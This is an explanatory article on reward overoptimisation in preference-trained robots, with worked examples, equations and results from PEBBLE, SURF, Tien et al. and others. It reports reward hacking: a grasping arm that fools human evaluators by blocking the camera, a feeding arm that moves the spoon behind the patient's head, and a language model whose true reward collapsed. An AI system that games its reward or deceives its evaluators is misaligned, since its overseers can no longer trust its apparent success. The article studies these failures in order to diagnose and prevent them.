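# Regularisation against reward overoptimisation in robots trained from human feedback

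## How a robot learns a reward from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine on people's judgements of its behaviour instead of a score written by an engineer. Most people know it from language models such as ChatGPT, but Lambert (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that its early applications were often control problems like those in robotics. A person watches two short clips of the robot and picks the better one. A neural network called the reward model learns a numerical reward from many such choices, and the robot then trains to collect as much of that reward as it can. Preference-based reinforcement learning is the broader term for this procedure, whether people or programs make the choices.

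The learned reward is only an estimate, so a robot that maximises it too hard can score well while doing the wrong thing. This is called reward overoptimisation. Regularisation makes it less likely by adding terms to the training objective. Where these terms can be added depends on the training method.

### States, actions, rewards and values

In one task from Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks, a robot arm has to slide a window open. At every time step the control program receives a *state*, a list of numbers that gives positions such as those of the gripper and the window handle, and returns an *action*. *Memory-Efficient Policy Libraries with Low-Rank Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a Meta-World action as a change in the gripper's position plus a torque for the gripper. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks the action for each state.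 It often gives probabilities over actions instead of a single action.

A *reward* is a number attached to each step. The *true reward* is the score that fully expresses what people want. In a simulator somebody has written it down, and the experimenter can hide it from the learner. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the *return*, the sum of rewards over an episode with later ones discounted:

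$$R_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k \, r_{t+k}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) sets it at 0.99, so a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The *value* of a state is the average return a policy would collect from there, given the randomness in its actions and in the world. An experimenter can calculate the return from a finished episode, but the value is a prediction, which most algorithms train a second network, the critic, to make.

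All of this assumes a reward, and a good reward for a robot is hard to write. In the simulator, a program can look up how far the window handle has moved, but on a real workbench someone has to measure it. Lee and colleagues list what earlier projects installed to take such measurements: accelerometers to detect an opening door, thermal cameras to detect pouring, and motion capture to track objects. For some goals, nobody knows how to compute the reward from the robot's sensor readings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of scrambling an egg. Other goals are hard to specify because they have too many parts. *REBEL* (Chakraborty, Singh and colleagues, 2023) points out that a robot driving outdoors should be quick, save fuel, avoid collisions and respect social norms, all at once.

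If a reward omits part of what people want, a robot can earn it without doing the task properly. Chakraborty and colleagues describe a hypothetical vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera shows no dirt, so it can earn the reward by driving right up to a wall without cleaning the floor. Lee and colleagues observed a similar problem in simulation. Their two-legged Walker, trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward, earned the maximum score while walking on one leg. When they trained it on 200 human comparisons instead, it learned to walk on both legs.

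People often cannot demonstrate what they want from a robot with many joints and an inhuman shape, but they can recognise it when they compare clips of the robot's behaviour. Christiano and colleagues also found that people compared clips much more consistently than they scored them.

### The training loop

Before 2017, researchers had learned rewards from preferences mostly in small problems with hand-made features. Christiano and colleagues extended the idea to deep neural networks and simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, using human feedback on less than 1% of the robots' experience. Later robotic methods keep their training loop, and PEBBLE adds an exploration phase before it.

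1. **Explore.** An untrained policy moves the arm at random, and clips of random twitching give a person little to choose between. PEBBLE therefore starts without any task. The policy earns an artificial reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited, computed as the logarithm of the distance to the $k$-th nearest stored state.
2. **Collect pairs.** The program cuts *segments*, short runs of states and actions, out of the stored experience and pairs them up. It can draw the pairs at random, or choose those on which several separately trained reward models disagree most. Choosing by disagreement helped PEBBLE on a four-legged walker but brought no extra gain on simpler bodies, and in some of the 2017 experiments it did harm.
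3. **Label.** A teacher prefers one segment, calls them equal, or declines to compare them, in which case the pair drops out. Christiano and colleagues showed clips of one to two seconds, and their contractors took three to five seconds over an average pair.
4. **Fit the reward model** to all the labels collected so far.
5. **Update the policy** with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, using the learned reward where the true one would normally go.
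6. **Repeat from step 2**, with fresh segments from the improved policy.

Collecting new comparisons throughout training matters because the policy visits new states as it improves. A reward model fitted only to clips of early attempts has no labels for those states, a mismatch called distribution shift. When Christiano and colleagues collected all labels at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. On the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it played endless identical rallies.

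### From choices to numbers: the Bradley-Terry model

Step 4 needs a bridge between a choice and a reward. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Write $\hat r$ for the learned reward and $\hat R(\sigma)$ for its sum over a segment $\sigma$. The model assumes that the probability of preferring segment $\sigma^1$ to segment $\sigma^0$ is

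$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)} + e^{\hat R(\sigma^0)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^0))}}$$

Christiano and colleagues compare it to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' Elo points predicts how often one beats the other.

Suppose the reward model gives one segment a total of 3 and the other a total of 2. Then $e^3 \approx 20.1$ and $e^2 \approx 7.4$, and the predicted probability that the teacher prefers the higher-scoring segment is $20.1 / 27.5 \approx 0.73$. Training compares this prediction with the label through the cross-entropy loss,

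$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\, y \log P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] + (1-y) \log P[\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1] \,\big]$$

where $y$ is 1 if the teacher preferred $\sigma^1$, 0 if the teacher preferred $\sigma^0$, and 0.5 for a tie. If the teacher did prefer the segment with 3, the loss is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If the teacher preferred the other, it is about 1.31, and the next training step pulls the two totals together harder than agreement would have pushed them apart.

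This loss depends only on the difference between the two segments' total rewards, so totals of 103 and 102 also give 0.73. Comparisons between segments of equal length therefore don't determine the overall level of the reward, and a training term that raises or lowers all rewards alike has little or no effect on agreement with the labels. The level has to be set by convention. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned reward to an average of zero, and Lee and colleagues mapped each step's reward into the range from −1 to 1.

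The loss also keeps falling as the model becomes more certain. For a pair that the teacher has labelled only once, the loss is 0.31 when the gap between the totals is 1 and less than 0.01 when the gap is 5. The formula doesn't account for how weakly a single label supports a gap of 5.

### PEBBLE and SURF

The 2017 method used *on-policy* algorithms, which learn only from experience the current policy has just produced and then discard it. This wastes data, but it keeps the rewards up to date as the reward model changes during training. *Off-policy* algorithms store past experience in a replay buffer and learn from it repeatedly, so they need far fewer steps in the environment. When the reward model changes, though, the buffer fills up with rewards from earlier versions of the model, and the critic trains on a mixture of old and new rewards for the same behaviour.

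Each time the reward model changes, PEBBLE recomputes the reward of every stored step with the new version. This *relabelling* lets PEBBLE use soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that trains a critic and a policy together and gives the policy a small bonus for keeping its actions varied. On the four-legged walker, relabelling alone improved performance markedly, and the exploration phase improved it further. Across three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 comparisons matched SAC trained on the true reward. Lee and colleagues allowed a rebuilt version of the 2017 method up to 2,100 comparisons, but it did not match its own counterpart trained on the true reward.

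Manipulation requires more comparisons. The budgets for the Meta-World tasks ranged from 2,500 to 50,000. At three to five seconds each, 50,000 comparisons would take one person about 42 to 69 hours for a single training run of one skill.

Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, went after that cost with two additions to PEBBLE. The first is *pseudo-labelling*. The buffer holds any number of segment pairs that no teacher has seen. SURF lets the reward model predict the preference for such a pair and, if the prediction is confident enough, treats it as a label:

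$$L_{\text{SURF}} = L(\text{teacher's labels}) + \lambda \cdot L(\text{pseudo-labels with confidence above } \tau)$$

Park and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 and the threshold $\tau$ to 0.99 or, for some tasks, 0.999. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the totals must differ by about 4.6 to reach the first threshold and about 6.9 to reach the second, so the pair with totals of 3 and 2 would not qualify.

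The other addition is *temporal cropping*. The program cuts a slightly shorter clip from each segment of a labelled pair and keeps the teacher's label, on the assumption that a person who preferred one segment would still prefer it with a few frames missing. The two clips must be the same length because the formula adds up rewards over steps, and a longer clip would score higher or lower just from its length.

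On Meta-World's Window Open task, SURF with 400 comparisons performed as well as SAC trained on the true reward. PEBBLE did much worse with the same number of comparisons. It needed 2,500 to match SAC, though Park and colleagues took this figure from the PEBBLE paper and did not measure it side by side. SURF matched true-reward training on four of the six manipulation tasks.

Training on pseudo-labels makes the reward model more confident about pairs on which it is already confident. When a confident prediction is wrong, the pseudo-label repeats the mistake. Park and colleagues regard the added confidence as a benefit, and with their high thresholds it evidently was one, but lowering the threshold to 0.95 made the results worse.

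### Simulated teachers

Almost none of these numbers come from experiments with human labellers. In most experiments a program, the *simulated teacher*, looks up the hidden true reward of both segments and labels the one with the larger total as preferred. It labels instantly and without fatigue, and because researchers have the true reward, they can measure how much of it the finished policy collects. They can also repeat a run ten times with different random seeds, which would be impractical if each run needed 69 hours of human labelling.

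A perfect teacher is unrealistic, however. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based methods, builds a set of flawed teachers from one formula, the Bradley-Terry model applied to each segment's total true reward multiplied by a constant $\beta$. At $\beta = 0$ the teacher chooses at random. At $\beta = 1$ a teacher comparing segments with true totals of 3 and 2 picks the better one 73% of the time, and as $\beta$ grows without limit the teacher becomes perfect.

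| Simulated teacher | What the program does | Human trait |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the larger true total | None |
| Stochastic | Chooses at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, $\beta = 1$ | Noisy judgement |
| Mistake | Flips one label in ten | Slips |
| Skip | Discards a pair if neither segment reaches a minimum total | Refusing to choose between two bad clips |
| Equal | Reports a tie if the totals differ by less than a threshold | Indifference |
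| Myopic | Multiplies a step's weight by 0.9 for each step that follows it | Remembering mainly the end |

The tie threshold usually changes with the robot's skill. In *RIME* (2024), a method for learning from noisy labels, it equals a tenth of the average reward the current policy earns over the length of a segment.

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and an updated version of a 2017 method with all six teachers in *B-Pref*. Both methods performed well with the oracle and with teachers that skip pairs or report ties, and skips and ties improved performance on the four-legged walker. With the mistaken and stochastic teachers, performance often dropped badly. Results obtained only with an oracle, including the comparisons of PEBBLE and SURF above, are therefore optimistic.

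Christiano and colleagues compared labels from people with labels from a simulated teacher. On their simulated robots, human labels ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient. But on one task, a four-legged body called Ant, people did considerably better than the program, apparently because the instructions asked them to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The human results are only a rough guide because they rest on a single run per task.

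Human and simulated teachers also differ in ways that label accuracy does not measure. People can judge only what they see, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty on large torques, which are invisible in a video, from the original rewards for those simulated robots. More importantly, a simulated teacher's labels reproduce every fault in the reward used to generate them. A program using the Walker's hand-written reward to label clips would not have penalised the one-legged gait. Researchers can therefore use simulated teachers to test whether a method recovers a *given* reward from few or faulty labels, but not whether that reward was what anyone wanted.

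### The two benchmark suites

The *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018) is a set of continuous control tasks that run in the MuJoCo physics simulator. One of the simplest, balancing a pole on a cart, has five sensor readings and one action (*Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images*, 2019). Researchers mostly test preference-based methods on the bodies that walk and run, especially Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped. According to *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021), an episode lasts 1,000 steps and scores fall between 0 and 1,000, which makes results comparable across tasks. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues also divide the return of a preference-trained policy by that of a policy trained on the true reward, so a score of 1 means the two policies earned the same return.

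*Meta-World* (2019) consists of 50 manipulation tasks, such as opening drawers, pressing buttons and pushing objects, all for one simulated Sawyer arm. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (2024), the arm receives a reward at every step that depends on distances to the goal. The main measure is the success rate, the share of attempts that complete the task, and *Meta-World+* (2025), a revised edition, keeps it. The suite was designed for policies that learn many tasks at once, but PEBBLE and SURF use it one task at a time. In PEBBLE's experiments, the starting and goal positions vary between episodes so that the arm cannot memorise a single motion.

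In both suites, the learner receives clean numerical states. A real robot has to deal with camera images, worn gears and objects that break, and neither suite tests for these.

### What a regulariser does

A training objective rewards agreement with data. When the data are few, many different solutions agree with them about equally well, and some of those are wild. A *regulariser* is a term added to the objective that makes the wild ones more expensive:

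$$\text{objective} = \text{misfit to the data} + \lambda \cdot \text{penalty}$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much evidence it takes to overcome the penalty. For the earlier pair with a single label, let $g$ be the gap between the two totals. Without a penalty, the loss $\ln(1 + e^{-g})$ keeps falling as $g$ grows, so the model drifts towards certainty. Adding a penalty of $0.05\,g^2$ gives the sum a minimum at $g \approx 1.6$, so a single label now leads to a moderate predicted preference of about 0.84. Repeated, consistent labels would widen the gap. The penalty also restrains the model when it is right, so if $\lambda$ is too large, the model can't learn even what the teacher has clearly shown.

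In preference-based training such a term can act in three places: the reward model, the value estimate and the policy.

Christiano and colleagues already regularised the reward model in several ways. They penalised large network weights, and tuned the penalty until the loss on held-out comparisons was between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training comparisons. In some tasks they also used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. And they assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which caps any predicted preference at 95% however large the gap in reward. *PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2024) allows for a penalty on the reward model's parameters in its general formulation of RLHF. REBEL also regularises the reward model, using agent preference, the value that the learned reward assigns to the robot's own policy.

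A regulariser can act on the value estimate by lowering the critic's predicted returns for actions that rarely appear in the stored experience. Training pushes the policy towards actions the critic rates highly, so an overestimate makes it favour worse actions even when the reward model is sound.

Regularising the policy constrains the robot's behaviour directly and leaves the learned reward unchanged. SAC's bonus for varied actions is a mild example, since it keeps the policy from committing to one action too early. A stricter method penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy, an earlier one that people already trust. The penalty is commonly proportional to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. The robot can still adopt new behaviour to increase the learned reward, but the gain has to exceed the penalty.

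## What reward overoptimisation is and how to recognise it

During training, an experimenter can plot a policy's return under the learned reward and its return under the true reward. The horizontal axis can be any measure of how much the policy has been optimised for the learned reward, such as training steps or distance from the starting policy. Usually both returns rise at first. Reward overoptimisation begins where the return under the learned reward keeps rising but the return under the true reward levels off or falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a stricter definition that requires the true return to fall.

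Here is an example with invented numbers. A robot arm feeds a patient with a spoon. The starting policy spills the food in 49.5% of attempts, feeds the patient in 49.5%, and moves the spoon past the mouth to behind the patient's head in 1%. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports the last outcome in simulation. The true rewards are 0 for spilling, 1 for feeding and −1 for going behind the head. The learned rewards are the same, except that going behind the head gets 2.

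Suppose optimisation multiplies the probability of each outcome by $e^{\eta \hat r}$, where $\hat r$ is its learned reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The number $\eta$ measures how hard the optimisation is. (This is also the exact solution when training maximises the learned reward minus a KL penalty with weight $1/\eta$.)

| $\eta$ | Spills | Feeds | Behind the head | Learned return | True return |
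|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 1.5 | 17% | 76% | 7% | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 3% | 69% | 28% | 1.24 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.2% | 25% | 75% | 1.75 | −0.50 |

The true return peaks near $\eta = 1.5$. Up to that point, optimisation mostly replaces spills with feeding. Once few spills remain, the learned return can rise much further only if the arm goes behind the head instead of feeding. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) prove that, under this kind of reweighting, the true return rises exactly as long as the learned and true returns are positively correlated across the behaviour that the current policy produces. The correlation across the starting policy's behaviour determines only whether the true return rises at the first step.

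### The curve in language models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this curve systematically. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest learned score.

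With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fitted the true score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-$n$, the curve is a parabola that peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$, and at twice that distance the optimised model returns to its starting quality. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trial and error, but they settled on the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the scores up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger reward models and more labels gave better true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

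They also worked out a case in which the curves separate without any overoptimisation. Suppose the learned score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Picking answers with high learned scores then partly selects for high noise. If the noise has the same variance as the true score, the true score rises only half as much as the learned score on average. The gap keeps widening, but the true score never falls. A large gap is therefore not enough to diagnose overoptimisation, which depends on whether the true score is rising or falling.

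Training a new reward model on fresh labels helps reduce overoptimisation. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that covering the same distance $d$ in $k$ rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final true score. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds in simulation, and overoptimisation shrank from round to round but did not disappear.

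### Telling it apart from other faults

A disappointing robot may have a different problem. Each of the faults below has a measurement that helps to identify it.

| Fault | What to measure | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitted reward model | Agreement with training labels and with held-out labels on similar clips | High on training labels, clearly lower on held-out ones |
| Reward wrong from the start | Correlation of learned and true return across the starting policy's episodes | Zero or negative |
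| Distribution shift | Difference between the states the policy visits now and those in the labelled clips | Large |
| Overestimated action values | The critic's predicted return and the learned return the policy then collects | Prediction far above what the policy collects |
| Undertrained policy | Learned return of this policy and of a policy known to be competent | The competent policy has the higher learned return |
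| Reward overoptimisation | Learned and true return at successive checkpoints | Learned return rises, true return stalls or falls |

Several of these need the true return, or at least a measure of task success that training does not use, so the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends logging real task metrics separately from the training reward. Not every robotics paper reports both. Chakraborty and colleagues motivate REBEL with a run in which PEBBLE reached a true return of about 500 out of a possible 1,000. They present their regulariser as a remedy for overoptimisation, but their learning curves show only the true return. A score of 500 is equally consistent with an undertrained policy, an overfitted reward model or a critic that overestimates returns.

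Overfitting and overoptimisation are easy to confuse because in both cases a score looks better than it should. Gao and colleagues treat overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the imperfect score is performance on a finite sample. In practice, an overfitted reward model already fails on new clips of the behaviour it was trained on, before any policy has been trained with it, whereas overoptimisation can happen even when the reward model judges those clips well.

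Distribution shift is the usual cause of overoptimisation, but it doesn't prove that overoptimisation has happened, since any policy that learns visits new states and the reward model may be right about them. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained policies to open a drawer and found that policies that had learned a bad habit from a faulty reward ended up about as far from the starting policy as those that had not. The reward model's agreement with fresh labels on clips of the current policy is more informative than distance. Where fresh labels are too expensive, the size of the policy's training gradient may be a useful warning sign. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that when a small language model learned mathematics from another model's verdicts, its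 training gradient grew just as the true reward collapsed. Nobody has shown that this sign is reliable on robots.

When the critic overestimates returns, the policy favours actions whose predicted returns it never receives, so the return it collects under the learned reward model stays low. The critic's estimate and the collected return need to use the same discount factor and the same version of the reward model, or they will differ even when the critic is accurate.

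### Evidence from robots

Tien and colleagues ran nearly all of these checks. They used three simulated tasks: moving an arm's tip to a target, feeding a patient, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they trained an expert policy on the true reward, mixed random actions into its behaviour to get clips of varying quality, and had a simulated teacher label 52,326 pairs of clips without errors. They then fitted a reward model to the labels and trained a new policy on it for a million steps. In each pair of numbers in the table, the first is for the policy trained on the learned reward and the second is for a policy trained on the true reward, averaged over three runs.

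| Task | Accuracy on held-out labels | Learned return | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

The held-out accuracy is close to the training accuracy, so overfitting does not explain the failures. Undertraining does not explain them either, because each failing policy collects *more* learned reward than the competent one. The learned reward was also not simply wrong from the start, since it ranked ordinary successes above ordinary failures.

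The reward model went wrong in situations the clips didn't cover. In nearly all the feeding clips, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, where a smaller signed distance to the mouth means the spoon is closer. The model learned to reward a smaller signed distance, which keeps shrinking as the spoon passes the mouth and goes behind the head. In the reaching task, high joint speeds were slightly correlated with success in the clips, so the arm folded up and spun. Spinning produced speeds far outside the labelled range, and even a slight preference for speed added up to a very large learned return.

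Validation accuracy was a poor guide to the final policy. When Tien and colleagues added noise to the labels, some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than others with 98.5%. They also compared learned and true rewards using EPIC, which measures the distance between two reward functions over a chosen set of states. The rewards learned from noisy labels appeared closer to the true reward than those learned from clean labels on the states in the labelled clips, but were further from it on the states that the trained policy visited.

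This evidence has two limitations. Tien and colleagues compare policies only at the end of training, so the study doesn't show when the learned reward and the true reward begin to diverge. They also collected all the labels before training, whereas PEBBLE and similar methods collect new ones during training, which should catch some of these errors.

Bakshi and Bose vary the amount of optimisation directly. Their simulated robot has a policy copied from example behaviour, and at each step a planner tests 256 noisy variations on that policy's next 20 actions. The planner scores each variation with a reward model trained on comparisons, averages the variations with more weight on those that score higher, and executes the first action of the averaged sequence. A temperature setting controls how strongly the average favours the highest scores. The planner uses the true simulator, so it makes no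 errors in predicting the robot's motion.

Harder search against a reward learned from 2,000 crowd-sourced comparisons cut the true return on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, from 480 to 262. When the same planner used the true reward, harder search raised the return from 884 to 980, so the loss came from the learned reward. The cause is less clear on Hopper, a one-legged jumper. Harder search cut the true return from 468 to 356 with the learned reward, but also from 575 to 396 with the true reward, because a planner that looks 20 steps ahead doesn't account for the robot falling over later. The test with the true reward is therefore needed to avoid attributing the whole drop to overoptimisation.

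On Meta-World's drawer task, raising the number of synthetic labels from 500 to 2,000 made hard search safe. On the plate-sliding task, the true return still fell from 977 to 319 with 2,000 labels. Human labels gave the most extreme result. One author labelled 300 pairs of drawer clips without knowing their true scores, and agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs where they stated a preference. With a reward model trained on these labels, the gentlest search opened the drawer in all 20 runs, but searches at a temperature of 0.1 or lower never opened it.

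*Dream2Reward* (2026) plots learned reward against true success for two reward models learned from demonstrations, on simulated manipulation tasks with five training runs each. On one task, the checkpoints with the highest scores from its own reward model all succeeded. Among the top fifth of checkpoints by the score of the rival model, Robo-Dopamine, the success rate was 0.5%. Someone using Robo-Dopamine's score to choose a checkpoint to deploy would nearly always have picked one that failed.

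### Why low error does not guarantee a good policy

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines two reward functions as *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite orders. In the paper's example, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and each clean room is truly worth 1. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, it and the true reward are hackable, because cleaning only the attic earns more reward than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen but is truly worth less. If the robot's reward counts the attic and the bedroom, the two rewards never rank two choices of rooms in strictly opposite orders.

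That safety disappears once the robot may act at random. One robot might clean only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. Under the reward for attic and bedroom, the first earns 1 and the second 0.9, but their true values are 1 and 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, when all randomised policies are allowed, two rewards are hackable unless they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. A reward fitted to a few thousand comparisons will hardly ever rank every policy as the true one does, so practically every useful learned reward is hackable. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a reward counts as hackable whenever a bad exchange exists, however unlikely training is to find it and however little true reward it would lose.

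*Regret* is the best achievable true return minus the true return of the policy that training produces. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri and colleagues (2025) study how regret relates to the reward model's error. Luo and colleagues cite that paper to support the point that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret after optimisation.

The feeding robot shows how this can happen. Its learned reward is correct except when the robot goes behind the head, where it is off by 3. The robot does this in 1% of attempts, so the average error is 0.03 and the learned reward misorders only about 2% of randomly drawn pairs of attempts. Yet the policy that maximises the learned reward always goes behind the head, so its regret is 2, the largest possible. If attempts behind the head were rarer, the average error would be smaller but the regret would still be 2. If they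 were one in a million, there would be only about a 0.2% chance that a thousand comparisons included one.

A KL penalty alone does not remove the problem. Suppose the starting policy goes behind the head once in a million attempts, the learned reward for it is 10, and $\eta$ is 2. The average error is now about 0.00001, but the optimised policy goes behind the head more than 99% of the time, because an extra $\ln(10^6)/\eta \approx 6.9$ in learned reward is enough to offset being a million times rarer. For any fixed penalty weight, one can construct a reward model with tiny average error and nearly maximal regret.

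A guarantee needs to connect the error to how far the policy moves. Bakshi and Bose prove one. Let $w$ be the factor by which the new policy makes an outcome more or less frequent than the starting policy did, let $s$ be the root-mean-square of $w - 1$ under the starting policy, and let $\sigma_e$ be the standard deviation of the reward model's error there. Then

$$|\text{true gain} - \text{learned gain}| \le \sigma_e \, s$$

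In the original feeding example, $\sigma_e$ is about 0.30. At $\eta = 1.5$, $s$ is 0.84 and the learned gain is 0.38, so the true gain must be at least 0.13, and it is in fact 0.21. For the policy that always goes behind the head, $s$ is almost 10, so the bound allows a discrepancy of 2.97. The actual discrepancy is exactly that large, because the learned return rises by 1.485 and the true return falls by the same amount.

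In regularised training, a low loss on the labels doesn't show how strong the regulariser should be, because the right strength depends on how wrong the reward model is about the behaviour that optimisation chooses from. Bakshi and Bose estimate this error from 100 ranked pairs of the planner's own proposals and limit the search accordingly. This limit was the safest fix they tried, but on the drawer and plate tasks it kept only 86–94% of the return that the copied policy earned without search. It also can't detect a bias that the reward model shares with the person who ranks the pairs.

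### Three hard cases

A simulated grasping arm from Christiano and colleagues (2017) is an example of such a shared bias. According to OpenAI's first-hand account, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the arm was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Skalse and colleagues describe the arm as tricking the reward model, whereas OpenAI describes it as tricking the human evaluators. The difference matters for diagnosis. If the evaluators' labels count as the truth, the reward model was right and the learned and true returns both rise, but if the truth is whether the gripper holds the object, only the learned return rises.

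Gao and colleagues mention this same arm as a case their experiments don't cover. They measure the mismatch between the reward model and the labels, not the mismatch between the labels and what people want. New labels from the same camera would have confirmed the mistake, while a contact sensor or a second viewpoint would have revealed it. OpenAI fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines into the scene so that the evaluators could judge depth. A regulariser that holds the reward model closer to its labels could not have fixed it, because the labels were wrong.

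In one thought experiment, a robot vacuum cleaner with a hand-written reward drives up to a wall so that its camera sees no dirt. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) has an earlier version, in which a cleaning robot closes its eyes. The curves of reward and true return can still be plotted, with the hand-written reward in place of the learned one, but the diagnosis depends on what the robot discovers first. If it learns to clean before it finds the wall, both curves rise and then diverge, which is overoptimisation. If it finds the wall first, the true return never rises, and the run looks like one with a reward that was wrong from the start.

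People who can see the whole room would give correct labels, but these would not be enough if the reward model received only the robot's camera image, in which a clean floor and a nearby wall both contain no dirt. Tien and colleagues tested a similar restriction by hiding the food particles from the reward model in the feeding task. The success rate dropped from 97% to 4%, with the spoon arriving at the mouth empty. A policy with the same restricted view succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward.

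The true return is ambiguous in the drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues. A robot had to open the middle one of several drawers, and training used Robometer, a reward model that scores camera images. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but failures in which the robot opened the upper drawer instead also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1% of attempts. Training on the simulator's record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, a change within the margin of error.

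If the true return is the success rate, training with Robometer improved it. If opening the wrong drawer is penalised as much as opening the right one is rewarded, the true return fell by 0.7 points while the learned reward rose, which is overoptimisation. Robometer's overall accuracy did not reveal this. It scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was a wrong drawer. Most other failures hardly moved a drawer and scored very low, so training replaced them with openings of both the right and the wrong drawer. The policies behaved the same way on a physical Franka arm, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8% to 24% of trials and successes from 11% to 18%.

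## Why a wrong reward is more dangerous in a physical machine

In the REBEL paper, Chakraborty and colleagues warn that a reward at odds with human preferences can lead to "catastrophic outcomes in the real world", especially in robotics. They offer no evidence for this and test their method only in simulation.

Papers from 2026 provide direct evidence that training on a learned reward can make a real robot behave worse. The further claim, that bad behaviour does more damage when a machine carries it out than when it appears as text on a screen, rests on several reasons, some better supported than others. Physical actions can be irreversible, and contact can injure people and break things. Robots must try untested actions to learn, cameras can mislead, and simulators leave out situations that robots later meet. A robot also moves before anyone can review the motion.

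### Learned rewards that misdirected real arms

A case is relevant here if the learned reward scored bad behaviour too highly and training on that reward made the behaviour more common, or at least preserved it. Robots injured people long before anyone trained them on learned rewards. If an arm hits a technician because someone disabled a safety gate or a sensor failed, the accident is not evidence about reward learning.

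Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, used reinforcement learning on a real arm to improve a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions. In one experiment the reward came from the *RoboReward* (2026) model, which grades a video of an attempt from 1 to 5. In a cluttered scene it often gave a 5 when the arm handled an object other than the target bowl. It recorded 45 false successes and only 6 real ones, and the false successes also ended attempts early. The arm's success rate still rose from 20% to 55%, but it reached 85% with the team's own reward model, Robometer, which produced no false successes.

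In a second task, the arm had to put corn into a pot before going on to the next step. The original policy tended to drop the corn beside the pot, and RoboReward often gave that a 5 too. After training, the arm often dropped the corn in various parts of the dish rack, and its success rate was still 20%. Because the policy was already misplacing the corn before training, this is better evidence that the reward failed to correct a fault than that it created one. The results come from 20 trials per policy, in a comparison Liang and colleagues made between a rival model and their own.

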